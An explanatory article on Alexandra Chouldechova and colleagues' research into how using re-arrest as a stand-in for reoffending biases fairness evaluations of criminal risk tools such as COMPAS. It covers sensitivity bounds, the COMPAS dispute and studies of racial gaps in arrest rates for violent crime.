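# Alexandra Chouldechova on biased labels and arrest as a proxy for offending in fairness evaluation

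## What a re-arrest label records and what it misses

A risk assessment instrument, or risk tool, scores how likely a person is to reoffend. American judges, probation officers and parole boards consult these scores when they decide whom to release before trial, what sentence to impose or how closely to supervise someone. Developers build a tool from past cases by fitting a rule that predicts people's later history from their age and criminal record. They check the tool by scoring a new set of people and counting, often after two years, how many had committed new crimes.

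Evaluators of risk tools usually count new arrests as a proxy, or recorded stand-in, for reoffending, though some count convictions or returns to prison. They can't count reoffending itself because a crime that the police never connect to anyone leaves no entry in a person's file. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova and several co-authors have asked how this substitution affects claims that a risk tool is racially fair or unfair.

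Chouldechova earned a doctorate in statistics at Stanford and taught at Carnegie Mellon University from 2014 to 2024, according to her Microsoft Research profile page, *Alex Chouldechova*. She now works at Microsoft Research, the affiliation she gives in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026). Her work on arrest appears in three papers. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020), presented at AISTATS, a conference on machine learning and statistics, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova showed how to compute how much bias in the arrest record would overturn a finding about fairness. Riccardo Fogliato, Alice Xiang, Zachary Lipton, Daniel Nagin and Chouldechova then examined race and the likelihood of arrest for violent crimes in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), presented at AIES, a conference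 on AI and ethics. The same five and Arun Kumar Kuchibhotla included crimes that victims never reported in *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records in Presence of Unreported Crimes* (2023), which was published in the *Annals of Applied Statistics* in 2024.

### Four measures on one table

Suppose a tool sorts 100 invented people into low and high risk, and an evaluator looks them up two years later.

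| | Low risk | High risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| New arrest | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The false positive rate is the share of non-recidivists whom the tool rated high risk, here 20 of 60, or 33 percent. The false negative rate is the share of recidivists whom it rated low risk, here 10 of 40, or 25 percent. Both are calculated among people with the same outcome. Positive predictive value is instead calculated among people the tool rated high risk, and is the share of them who recidivate, here 30 of 50, or 60 percent.

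A tool is calibrated between two groups if people with the same score have the same rate of the outcome in both groups. In the table, 20 percent of the low-risk people and 60 percent of the high-risk people have a new arrest, so calibration would require the same two rates in a second group. That group could still have quite different error rates if more of its members were in the high-risk column.

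### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016, the news organization ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10. Reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and matched them to later criminal records. They treated any score above 4 as higher risk, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Among defendants with no new arrest, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants were rated higher risk, a false positive rate of 45 percent, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants, or 23 percent. The false negative rate was higher for white defendants, at 48 percent, than for Black defendants, at 28 percent. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

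Northpointe (now Equivant), the company behind COMPAS, objected that these statistics ignored the different base rates of recidivism in the two groups. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* lists this objection first among its findings. The company and other critics preferred to test whether a given score meant the same thing for everyone. COMPAS did well on that test. ProPublica's own counts gave a positive predictive value of 63 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants.

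Both sets of numbers were right, and they had to come apart. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with one identity. Write p for the share of a group who recidivate, PPV for positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the two error rates. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The invented table satisfies the equation: 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.75 is one third. In another group with the same PPV of 60 percent and FNR of 25 percent, but where half the people recidivate, the first factor rises from two thirds to 1. The false positive rate must then be 50 percent, however the tool is designed. If PPV matches across groups and p does not, at least one of the error rates must differ. In the Broward data, p was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, so some imbalance in PPV or the error rates was certain.

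Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for scores with any number of levels. They showed that their fairness conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

The base rates were somewhat off because the reporters had misapplied a cutoff date. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified the mistake, and correcting it lowered the overall two-year recidivism rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. The predictive values also changed, while the error rates hardly did. Going back to the files can fix that kind of mistake, but problems with what the files record are harder to fix and remain even when everyone processes them correctly.

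### Re-arrest as the truth

Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the score as a prediction of "a new misdemeanor or felony offense within two years". When the company tested the tool in 2009, it counted fingerprintable arrests that led to a charge. ProPublica read both documents and chose a new arrest within two years as its measure. Kleinberg and colleagues describe recidivism as "future arrest" without discussing the definition further. Chouldechova used the same Broward outcomes in 2016 and called them recidivism. The parties disagreed about which statistic to compute, but nobody in the main exchange disputed the outcome data they all used.

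The 2020 paper distinguishes the observed label in that column, Y, from the true outcome, Y\*. The observed label is Y = 1 if the police arrested the person again, and the true outcome is Y\* = 1 if the person reoffended. Fogliato and colleagues are interested in Y\* because a crime harms its victim and the public just as much whether or not an arrest follows. If a risk tool exists to protect the public, the fairness question is whether it predicts Y\* equally well for everyone, but every published COMPAS figure is based on Y.

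The split also changes how to interpret the impossibility result. The 51 and 39 percent are re-arrest rates, which can differ between two groups because their members commit crimes at different rates or because the police catch them at different rates. Criminologists call the second cause differential selection. Arrest records alone don't show how much each cause contributes, so they can't establish that unequal error rates are a by-product of unequal recidivism, perhaps a harmless one, as many people took the result to mean.

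Drug crime is the clearest case for the second cause. Fogliato and colleagues cite a 2014 Brookings Institution analysis by Jonathan Rothwell: in surveys, white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offenses. Surveys of this kind rest on what people will admit, and they cover the general population, whereas a risk tool scores people already in custody or under supervision. They are better evidence for the direction of the gap than for its size among defendants. Still, the direction matters here, since lower-level offenses make up most arrests in the data that developers use. (For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that enforcement differs much less.)

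The authors use the term "target variable bias" for a discrepancy between Y and Y\* that differs between groups. Epidemiologists call much the same thing differential outcome misclassification. Earlier writers on risk tools had raised concerns about noisy labels, but the authors say none had formally analyzed how the noise affects an evaluation.

### Moving ten people

A person who reoffended without being re-arrested is a hidden recidivist. The evaluator counts that person as a success and, if the tool rated them high risk, as a false positive. The paper uses α for the share of a group who are hidden recidivists, and divides it into α1, the part rated high risk, and α0, the part rated low risk.

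In the earlier example of 100 invented people, if ten of the 60 without a new arrest did reoffend, α is 0.10. If five of those ten had high scores and five had low scores, the high-risk column would hold 35 people who reoffended and 15 who did not, and the low-risk column would hold 15 who reoffended and 35 who did not. If all ten had low scores, the high-risk column would hold 30 who reoffended and 20 who did not, and the low-risk column would hold 20 and 30.

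| | Measured on re-arrest | Ten hidden, five in each column | Ten hidden, all low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 33% | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 30% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Outcome rate among low-risk people | 20% | 30% | 40% |

For the same set of scores, a tool's true false positive rate can be higher or lower than the measured one, depending on who reoffended without being caught. Arrest records don't identify those people, so the authors give bounds on each metric rather than corrected values.

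Fairness evaluations compare groups, and unequal policing can distort the comparison. Suppose the original table describes 100 people in Eastside and also 100 people in Westside. The tool passes every test, with equal error rates, equal predictive value, and calibration at both scores. But police patrol Eastside so heavily that they arrest everyone who reoffends there, while in Westside they miss ten people who reoffend, five from each column. The actual chance of reoffending with a high-risk score is then 60 percent in Eastside and 70 percent in Westside. With a low-risk score, it is 20 percent in Eastside and 30 percent in Westside. The false negative rates are 25 and 30 percent. A judge who detains everyone with a high score therefore holds Eastside residents to a stricter standard, and a reader could not detect this from the evaluation. Developers also train their tools on arrests, so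 the same bias can affect both the tool and the data used to check it.

In the *Annals* paper, Fogliato and colleagues combine police records with a national survey of crime victims to estimate that the police learn of about half of violent offenses and that about one in five violent offenses leads to an arrest. These rates are per offense, whereas α is measured per person. Someone who commits three violent offenses, with an independent one-in-five chance of arrest each time, has a 49 percent chance of at least one arrest. The share of reoffenders who are never arrested is therefore smaller than the share of offenses that don't lead to an arrest, but it is not negligible.

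The label can also be wrong in the other direction, since the police sometimes arrest people who have done nothing. The 2020 paper assumes in its main analysis that this doesn't happen, but acknowledges that the assumption is implausible and serves to keep the algebra short.

### Random misses and lopsided ones

Missing labels would distort the evaluation less if the police missed reoffenders at random. In Westside, 35 of the 50 high-risk people and 15 of the 50 low-risk people reoffended. If the police missed one reoffender in five regardless of score, they would arrest 28 of the high-risk reoffenders and 12 of the low-risk ones. The recorded false negative rate would be 12 of 40, or 30 percent, which matches the true rate because the people arrested are representative of everyone who reoffended. The recorded reoffending rate would still fall, from 70 to 56 percent among high-risk people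 and from 30 to 24 percent among low-risk people, each four fifths of the true rate.

If re-arrest data miss one in five reoffenders in every group, re-arrest rates are 80 percent of reoffending rates in every group. Groups with equal re-arrest rates then also have equal reoffending rates, so a finding about calibration still holds. The false positive rate, however, rises from 30 to 37 percent, because some reoffenders who were not re-arrested are counted as false positives. The size of the change depends on the group's base rate, so even random noise can create or remove a gap between groups in false positive rates.

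If the miss rate differs by group, equal calibration on re-arrest also no longer implies equal calibration on reoffending. Suppose 60 percent of high-risk people in each of two groups are re-arrested, and the police miss 20 percent of reoffenders in one group and 25 percent in the other. The true reoffending rates are then 75 percent (0.60/0.80) and 80 percent (0.60/0.75). A larger sample would not correct this, because it would only make the estimates of the two re-arrest rates more precise.

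An evaluator who knew the miss rates could correct for them. Fogliato and colleagues tried two statistical methods of estimating these rates from the observed COMPAS data alone, assuming that misses are random within each racial group. The first method assumes that some type of person is certain to reoffend, so that the highest re-arrest probability for any type shows how often the police catch people who reoffend. Across four prediction models, it put the miss rate at 12 to 18 percent for white defendants and 7 to 12 percent for Black defendants. The second makes the much stronger assumption that a person's recorded characteristics determine whether they will reoffend. It put the miss rate at 54 to 55 percent for white defendants and 42 to 44 percent for Black defendants. The researchers attribute these results to assumptions that are unlikely to hold and models that predict poorly, and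 in their main analysis they treat the amount of noise as unknown and vary it.

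## How much label bias would overturn a fairness finding

An evaluator who doesn't know how many reoffenders the police missed can still work out how many they would have to have missed to change a finding about fairness. This is a sensitivity analysis, in which statisticians gradually relax an assumption that nobody can test and see when the conclusion changes. Fogliato and colleagues start by assuming that the arrest record is complete, then raise α, the share of a group who are hidden recidivists. At α = 0, re-arrest and reoffending are the same thing. As α grows, each fairness metric widens from a single number into a range, and the evaluator looks for the point where one group's range reaches the other group's figure.

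The paper makes two simplifying assumptions: the police never arrest anyone who hasn't reoffended, and all the hidden recidivists are white. The second is unrealistic, because the police miss some Black reoffenders too, but it lets a single number, α, represent the difference in enforcement. The figures for Black defendants stay as measured, and only those for white defendants change. The supplement also covers the case with hidden recidivists in both groups. Each group then has its own α and its own range, so the gap between them depends on two uncertain figures.

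### Deriving the bounds

The letter p followed by two digits is the share of white defendants who fall in a given cell of the recorded table. The first digit is 1 for a new arrest and 0 for none, and the second is 1 for a high-risk rating and 0 for a low-risk one. The evaluator gets the true table by moving the hidden recidivists from the "no new arrest" row to the row below it.

| | Low risk | High risk |
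|---|---|---|
| Recorded: no new arrest | p00 | p01 |
| Recorded: new arrest | p10 | p11 |
| True: did not reoffend | p00 − α0 | p01 − α1 |
| True: reoffended | p10 + α0 | p11 + α1 |

The column totals stay the same, since the tool had already rated everyone before any of this happened. The true metrics follow from the lower two rows:

- true false positive rate = (p01 − α1) / (p00 + p01 − α)
- true false negative rate = (p10 + α0) / (p10 + p11 + α)
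- true positive predictive value = (p11 + α1) / (p01 + p11)

The evaluator chooses α but can't see how it splits into α0 and α1. With α fixed, if one hidden recidivist was rated high risk rather than low risk, the false positive and false negative rates are both lower and the predictive value is higher. All three metrics therefore reach their limits when as many hidden recidivists as possible were rated high risk, or as many as possible were rated low risk. These two extremes give the bounds in the paper's theorem. Both would produce the same arrest record, so nobody can narrow the bounds without further assumptions.

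### COMPAS if both groups reoffend equally

In ProPublica's data the police re-arrested 966 of 2,454 white defendants and 1,901 of 3,696 Black defendants, a gap of 12 percentage points. Fogliato and colleagues ask what would follow if the whole gap came from policing. That takes α = 0.12, or about 296 white defendants who reoffended without a new arrest. The police would have missed 23 percent of white reoffenders and no Black ones. (ProPublica's cutoff-date mistake, which *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* corrected, inflates the re-arrest rates, so the exact α would shift somewhat in clean data.)

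| | Black, measured | White, measured | White, α = 0.12, all hidden rated low | White, α = 0.12, all hidden rated high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending rate | 51% | 39% | 51% | 51% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 29% | 4% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 60% | 37% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% | 59% | 94% |

Both error-rate gaps remain. The white false positive rate can't rise above 29 percent, well below the Black rate of 45 percent, and the white false negative rate can't fall below 37 percent, still above the Black rate of 28 percent.

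Raising α further shows how robust ProPublica's finding is under these assumptions. For the white false positive rate to match the Black one, about 710 white defendants, 29 percent of the group, would have to be hidden recidivists, all with low-risk ratings. The white reoffending rate would then be 68 percent. No value of α would close the gap in false negative rates. Even if all 349 white defendants with a high-risk rating and no new arrest had reoffended, the white false negative rate would still be 35 percent.

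Predictive value is far more sensitive to label bias, and the company relied on that kind of measure to defend COMPAS. About 33 hidden recidivists among the high-risk white defendants would raise the predictive value for white defendants to that for Black defendants. With any more, a high-risk rating would mean a greater chance of reoffending for a white defendant than for a Black one.

### Why the two error gaps can't both shrink

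The gaps could shrink together only if the white false positive rate rose while the white false negative rate fell. Fogliato and colleagues prove that this can't happen for any tool that does better than chance.

Correcting the label removes hidden recidivists, people who reoffended but were not rearrested, from the pool of non-recidivists. The false positive rate rises if high-risk ratings are rarer among the people removed than in the pool as a whole. In the COMPAS data, 23 percent of the white defendants without a new arrest had a high-risk rating, so their false positive rate rises only if fewer than 23 percent of the hidden recidivists among them had one.

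The correction also adds the same people to the pool of reoffenders. The false negative rate falls only if more than 52 percent of them were rated high-risk, the share among the reoffenders already there. Their share can't be both below 23 percent and above 52 percent, so the correction can't narrow both gaps. If it is between those two figures, both gaps widen.

At α = 0.12, the two groups reoffend at the same rate, but their error rates still differ. This bears on a common reading of the COMPAS dispute, that unequal error rates are just a mathematical consequence of the groups recidivating at different rates. ProPublica's counts support a similar conclusion. COMPAS put 59 percent of Black defendants and 35 percent of white defendants in the higher-risk category. If two groups had the same reoffending rate and the same false positive and false negative rates, they would have the same share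 of high-risk ratings. So if true reoffending is equal, at least one error rate must differ, whatever the pattern of label errors in either group.

None of this shows that the groups reoffend at the same rate. If the true α is near zero, the old explanation may still account for much of the gaps.

### Accuracy

The authors also bound the area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of how well a score ranks people. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen recidivist has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-recidivist, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 for random scoring and 1 for a perfect ranking.

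The score's AUC for white defendants is 0.69 when measured on re-arrest. If one in twenty white defendants is a hidden recidivist (α = 0.05), the true AUC could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76. According to ProPublica, Northpointe's own validation study used a rule of thumb in which 0.70 or more is satisfactory and 0.60 to 0.70 is low to moderate, so α = 0.05 is enough to make it unclear which category the score belongs in. At α = 0.12, the true AUC could be anywhere from 0.51, which is nearly useless, to 0.84, which is very good.

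### Calibration

One way to test calibration is to check whether race still helps predict the outcome once the score is known. Criminologists usually do this with a logistic regression of the outcome on score and race. On the COMPAS data, calibration can fail this kind of test at α as low as 0.04 if the hidden recidivists have certain scores. At about 0.07, it may fail whatever their scores are.

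The paper also uses a chi-squared test, which compares the number of recidivists in each group with the number expected if the groups had equal rates. With this test, 20 hidden recidivists, less than 1 percent of the white defendants, are enough to overturn the finding of calibration. If they have to be spread out, it takes 30.

An invented example shows how so few people can matter. Suppose 150 white and 300 Black defendants have the same score, and the police re-arrest 60 percent of each group. If another 20 white defendants reoffended without being caught, the true rate for white defendants would be 73 percent. If the two groups' true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a hundred samples. If the same 20 people were spread over ten scores, the gap at each score would be much harder to tell from noise.

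The paper's second data set covers 55,031 offenders sentenced in Pennsylvania. Unlike the first analysis, this one starts from an apparent disparity: measured on re-arrest, the scores are not calibrated between Black and white offenders. Label bias could explain that disparity with α at about 0.03. The paper equates this to 1,001 white offenders who reoffended but were not re-arrested, or 6.9 percent of all white offenders who truly reoffended. A critic who called the tool biased based on the arrest data would need to rule out an error of that size.

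The paper's Pennsylvania passages describe the miscalibration in opposite directions in two places. The result requires white offenders to have a lower re-arrest rate than Black offenders with the same score, because counting hidden recidivists can only raise the white rate. The paper also says that 65.4 percent of the offenders are white, which would be about 35,990 people, but elsewhere it uses a count of 31,607. This discrepancy matters little here, because 1,001 people are about 3 percent of either number.

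### Are the bounds too wide?

A range of 4 to 29 percent for a false positive rate may seem too wide to be useful, and its ends rest on unlikely assumptions. The low end assumes that every white reoffender who escaped arrest was rated high-risk, and the high end assumes that none were. If COMPAS has any predictive power, the true rate is probably somewhere in between. In their supplement, Fogliato and colleagues address the concern that their bounds are too conservative by simulating which ratings the hidden reoffenders might have had.

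ProPublica's counts allow a rough version of the same exercise. If the 296 hidden recidivists had high-risk ratings as often as the white defendants whom the police re-arrested (52 percent), the true false positive rate would be 16 percent, the false negative rate would stay at 48 percent, and the predictive value would be 77 percent. If they had high-risk ratings only as often as the white defendants with no new arrest (23 percent), the false positive rate would be 23 percent, the false negative rate 55 percent, and the predictive value 67 percent.

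These guesses about people nobody can identify are plausible, and they narrow the ranges considerably. The fairness claims still fail, because in both cases the error gaps are at least as wide as in the recorded data, and the predictive value for white defendants, at 67 or 77 percent, now exceeds the 63 percent for Black defendants. Computing the extremes is still useful because a finding that holds across the whole range, as the error-rate gaps do at α = 0.12, doesn't depend on a guess about who offended without being caught, as it would if it failed somewhere within the range.

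### The same bounds by computer

Fogliato and colleagues derived their bounds by hand for one kind of error. A different assumption requires new algebra, which soon becomes unmanageable when several data problems are combined. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) automated this work. The user draws a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, to describe how the recorded label arises, and caps the share of people whose label may be wrong. A solver searches all the causal models that fit the graph and the data, and returns the lowest and highest values the metric could take. The only data it needs are each person's group, recorded outcome and prediction.

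The researchers first recreated the 2020 analysis with a predictor trained on COMPAS data. The computed bounds matched the algebraic ones at every point they checked. They then reversed the one-sided assumption, supposing that police catch everyone who reoffends and that all the errors are false arrests. They consider this less realistic for COMPAS, but it greatly changed the shape of the bounds. For example, predictive value can only rise if the errors are missed reoffenders, but can only fall if they are false arrests.

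The COMPAS gaps in error rates also remain under the reversal. If the difference in re-arrest rates came entirely from false arrests of Black defendants, about 446 of them in ProPublica's data, the true reoffending rate would be 39 percent in both groups. By the same arithmetic as before, the false positive rate would be between 36 and 56 percent for Black defendants, against 23 percent for white defendants, and the false negative rate would be between 6 and 37 percent, against 48 percent. The predictive value for Black defendants, however, could be as low as 42 percent.

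In a third variation, Fawkes and colleagues assumed that the chance of a missed arrest depends only on a reoffender's group. The bounds on the false positive rate and predictive value tightened sharply, and the false negative rate no longer changed, as in the Westside example with random misses. (The formula for the false positive rate in their appendix has p10 where their derivation calls for p11.) They warn that an unrealistic assumption can make a shaky finding look solid, and advise running the analysis first with as few assumptions as possible, to see how much of the precision comes from each added assumption.

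They then tested 14 data sets that fairness researchers commonly use, from credit, education, employment and criminal justice. They trained 18 classifiers on each to satisfy various fairness metrics, then computed how badly each metric could fail if the data were slightly wrong in one of several ways, including label error. Small errors were often enough to make a passed test uninformative. On Adult, a census data set, the worst-case gap in error rates reached the metric's maximum when they allowed up to 5 percent of labels to be wrong and up to 5 percent of the population to be missing.

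Equal predictive value was generally the most fragile standard, and this was especially clear on some data sets, including COMPAS. On others, such as the German credit and law school data, false negative rates and the predictive value of low-risk ratings tended to be the most fragile. Demographic parity, which requires only that the tool give the same share of each group a high-risk rating, was the most robust. Wrong labels can't affect that comparison because it doesn't use the labels, but for the same reason a tool that rated people at random would pass.

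## Whether arrest tracks offending in violent crime

The bounds show how many hidden recidivists would overturn a finding. To judge whether the finding is likely to hold, an evaluator also needs some idea of how many there are, and in which group. Violent crime offers the best evidence on this because the victim usually sees the offender and can describe them to the police or a survey interviewer, whereas victims of burglary and theft often can't. Many researchers also consider violent arrests the most reliable outcome for testing a risk tool.

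### The case for violent arrests

Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp, who tested a federal risk tool for racial bias in 2016, called arrest for a violent crime "the most unbiased criterion" available. In *Racial Disproportionality in U.S. State Prisons*, Beck and Blumstein (2018) compared the racial makeup of offenders, as victims reported it, with that of the people police arrested. They found the two were close and took this as support for using arrest as an indicator of involvement in violent crime.

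That match is the first of three reasons for the view in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*. The second is that several studies of violent crimes known to police found lower arrest rates for Black offenders than for white ones, the opposite of what over-policing would be expected to produce. The third is that officers have much less discretion over whether to arrest someone for a violent crime than for a minor one.

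The first two pieces of evidence concern averages. If police arrest 20 percent of offenders in one city and 60 percent in another, the racial mix of arrestees could still match that of offenders nationally, but a re-arrest label would miss a far larger share of reoffenders in the first city. Fogliato, Chouldechova and their co-authors therefore looked at how the chance of arrest varies from crime to crime.

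### Arrest rates in 16 states

The researchers used the FBI's National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS), to which police agencies submit details of each crime they learn about, including the victim's and offender's race. The data cover 2007 to 2016 in the 16 states that submitted all their crime data through NIBRS in 2014. The researchers kept incidents with one victim and one offender, each listed as Black or white. They dropped cases that police had closed without an arrest for reasons outside their control, such as the offender's death or the victim's refusal to cooperate. About 3.5 million incidents remained, roughly three quarters of them simple assaults.

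| Offense | Incidents | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders | Average gap within a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 9,181 | 73% | 67% | 2 points |
| Rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% | 2 points |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% | 11 points |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% | 6 points |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% | 6 points |
| All five | 3,479,346 | 56% | 42% | |

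White offenders were arrested at a higher rate than Black offenders for every offense, though the gap was small for murder and rape. These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that arrestees and offenders have the same racial mix. Black people were 41 percent of the offenders in these records, but at these rates they would be about 34 percent of those arrested.

The gap in arrest rates comes almost entirely from crimes in which the offender and victim were of the same race. Police made an arrest in 58 percent of simple assaults by white offenders on white victims and in 42 percent of those by Black offenders on Black victims. When the offender and victim were of different races, the rates were within two percentage points of each other for every offense except robbery.

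### Memphis and Nashville

Much of the racial difference in arrest rates depends on where the crime happened. In Memphis, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89 percent of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54 percent led to an arrest, and 57 percent of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51 percent of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and 5 percent of those by white offenders.

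A rough calculation shows the effect on the statewide figures. Suppose police arrest 26 percent of offenders of either race in Memphis and 54 percent of offenders of either race elsewhere in Tennessee. The statewide arrest rate would then be 40 percent for Black offenders (0.51 × 26 + 0.49 × 54) and 53 percent for white offenders (0.05 × 26 + 0.95 × 54). Even with no racial difference in arrest rates within either area, the statewide gap would be 13 points, compared with the actual gap of 20 points.

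Detroit has the same effect in Michigan. Police there made arrests in 20 percent of simple assaults, compared with 43 percent in the rest of the state, and the city accounted for 36 percent of Michigan's incidents with Black offenders but 2 percent of those with white offenders. South Carolina fits the pattern less well, with large gaps both in its core cities and outside them. Across most of the states, agencies with a larger share of Black offenders tended to have lower arrest rates (a correlation of −0.29). Some of the gap remained even within individual agencies, where arrest rates were usually higher for white offenders.

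Differences between places may matter more for a risk tool than the racial gap. Fewer than 35 percent of simple assaults in Arkansas led to an arrest, compared with 82 percent in Vermont. Some of that difference may come from record-keeping, since an agency that doesn't submit its unsolved cases will appear to solve nearly all its cases.

### A coefficient that changes sign

The researchers next asked whether details of the crimes could explain the gap. For each offense they fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an arrest change with each characteristic when the others stay fixed. The characteristics included age, sex, injuries, weapons, whether the victim knew the offender, and the agency's size and share of Black offenders.

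The coefficient for white offenders was 0.24 in robbery, 0.04 in simple assault and 0.03 in aggravated assault. The coefficients in rape (0.04) and murder (−0.20) were not statistically significant at the study's 1 percent level. The robbery coefficient multiplies the odds of arrest by 1.27, which would raise a 19 percent chance of arrest to about 23 percent, far below the 36 percent in the raw data. Other characteristics mattered more. The odds of arrest fell by more than half if the robber was a stranger to the victim.

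These coefficients describe the effect of race only if the model has the right form, and the authors tested that. If a regression is correctly specified, its coefficients should stay about the same when the mix of cases changes. They therefore refitted the model on different slices of the data, such as incidents with only Black victims or only young offenders, drawing 100 random resamples of each slice to see how much the estimate moved by chance. (They left out murder because there were too few cases.)

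The race coefficient varied greatly with the victim's race, the type of crime and the racial mix of offenders in each agency. When the victim was white, white offenders were usually more likely to be arrested than Black offenders. This association was weaker when the victim was Black, and for rape and simple assault with Black victims it reversed. For assaults, the association was positive in agencies with racially mixed offenders and weak or negative where nearly all offenders were of one race. A single coefficient averages over these patterns, so it depends on which crimes are in the data. The authors conclude that the coefficient supports no causal claim about race, and that earlier studies with similar models have the same problem.

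### Neglect or distrust

The authors offer two explanations, which could both be true, for why police make fewer arrests where more of the offenders are Black. One is that police put less effort into crimes with Black victims, especially the less serious ones. This would explain why the gaps are smaller for murder and rape, which police have less freedom to neglect. It also fits the weaker association for Black victims, which suggests that white offenders benefit most when the victim is Black.

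Staffing figures offer less support for neglect as an explanation. Agencies with larger shares of Black offenders had somewhat more officers per resident and about the same number per incident. Any neglect would have to be in how officers spend their time, which NIBRS doesn't record.

The other explanation is that people in heavily policed Black neighborhoods trust the police less, or fear retaliation, and so are less willing to help identify a suspect. NIBRS has almost no data on cooperation, but it does show how often police closed a case because the victim refused to cooperate, and that share did not differ by race. This is a weak test because police can close a case that way only after identifying the offender, which they may be unable to do if witnesses don't talk. Surveys suggest that crimes with Black victims are reported to the police at least as often as crimes with other victims,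 so any distrust would have to reduce cooperation mainly after the report.

Differences in law and recording could also produce part of the pattern. Some jurisdictions require an arrest whenever someone reports violence by an intimate partner, which raises the arrest rate for simple assault there regardless of the race of the people involved.

### Adding the crimes nobody reported

Police records leave out crimes that nobody reported. To account for these, Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023) used the National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS) in *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*. The survey asks a national sample of US households about crimes they have suffered and whether the police found out.

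They first used 11,145 single-offender incidents from the 2003 to 2020 surveys to estimate how the chance that police learn of a crime depends on its characteristics, such as the type of offense, the injuries and the ages of those involved. They then applied that model to about 3.3 million NIBRS records from 2006 to 2015 and weighted each record by the inverse of its estimated chance of being reported. For example, a recorded crime with an estimated 50% chance of being reported counts as two crimes.

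The model estimates that police learn of 51 percent of robberies by white offenders, so 100 recorded robberies correspond to about 196 actual ones. Police made an arrest in 33 of the 100. Since an unreported robbery can't lead to an arrest, the arrest rate for all robberies by white offenders, reported or not, is 33 out of 196, or about 17 percent.

Criminologists had tried a simpler version in 1979, multiplying the number of recorded crimes of each type by a fixed ratio of actual to reported crimes. That works only if the survey and the police records (NIBRS) contain the same mix of crimes. But the victim knew the offender in about 60 percent of the aggravated assaults in the survey, compared with 85 percent of those in NIBRS. Weighting each record separately allows for such differences.

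In the table below, each pair of percentages gives white offenders first and Black offenders second. The odds ratio compares a white offender's odds of arrest with a Black offender's in an otherwise similar crime, and a ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Offense | Known to police | Arrest rate, known crimes | Arrest rate, all crimes | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex offenses | 19% / 21% | 24% / 22% | 5% / 5% | 1.00 |
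| Robbery | 51% / 55% | 33% / 17% | 17% / 9% | 1.23 |
| Aggravated assault | 60% / 63% | 56% / 40% | 34% / 25% | 1.03 |
| Simple assault | 45% / 47% | 50% / 38% | 22% / 18% | 1.01 |
| All four | 44% / 48% | 49% / 37% | 21% / 17% | |

The arrest rates for known crimes are lower than in the earlier study, partly because this study counts most cases closed for reasons outside police control as having no arrest.

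Counting unreported crimes cuts both groups' arrest rates by more than half and shrinks the gap between them from 12 points to 4. Police also learned of a slightly larger share of the crimes by Black offenders, which accounts for a small part of the narrowing. The standard errors on the rates that count unreported crimes are 7 points for white offenders and 5 for Black offenders, both larger than the gap. Only robbery shows a clear difference once the model includes the crime's characteristics. The main analysis leaves out robberies with several offenders, which are about half of all robberies, but adding them changed the odds ratio only to 1.18.

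When the researchers repeated the reweighting check, the race coefficient was again unstable, and for assaults the pattern by victim's race reversed. White offenders were more likely than Black offenders to be arrested when the victim was Black, and almost equally likely when the victim was white. This weakens one of the findings that had favored the neglect explanation. The later model doesn't include the share of Black offenders in each agency, which may explain part of the reversal.

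### How far to trust the estimates

The weighting assumes that crimes with the same recorded characteristics are equally likely to reach the police in both data sets. The public survey files give the region and whether the crime happened in a metropolitan area, but not the city. If victims in Memphis call the police less often than similar victims in Nashville, the model won't account for the difference. The earlier study found that differences between cities produce much of the racial gap.

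Fogliato and colleagues also tried a more flexible combination of machine-learning models for the reporting step. The results for robbery and assault hardly changed, but the estimated reporting rate for sex offenses rose substantially. The reporting rates for sex offenses also have standard errors of 17 to 19 percentage points, so the sex-offense figures are highly unreliable.

"White" is also a broad category in both studies. Many agencies leave the ethnicity field blank, so the researchers couldn't analyze Hispanic people separately. Agencies that did fill it in listed about 90 percent of Hispanic offenders as white. If police arrest Hispanic offenders at a different rate from other white offenders, these data wouldn't show the difference.

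Both studies assume that every person arrested committed the crime. A wrongful arrest creates two errors in re-arrest labels, because the actual offender looks like a non-recidivist and an innocent person looks like a recidivist. The authors cite evidence that wrongful arrests may be a considerable share of all arrests even for the most serious crimes, but NIBRS doesn't identify them.

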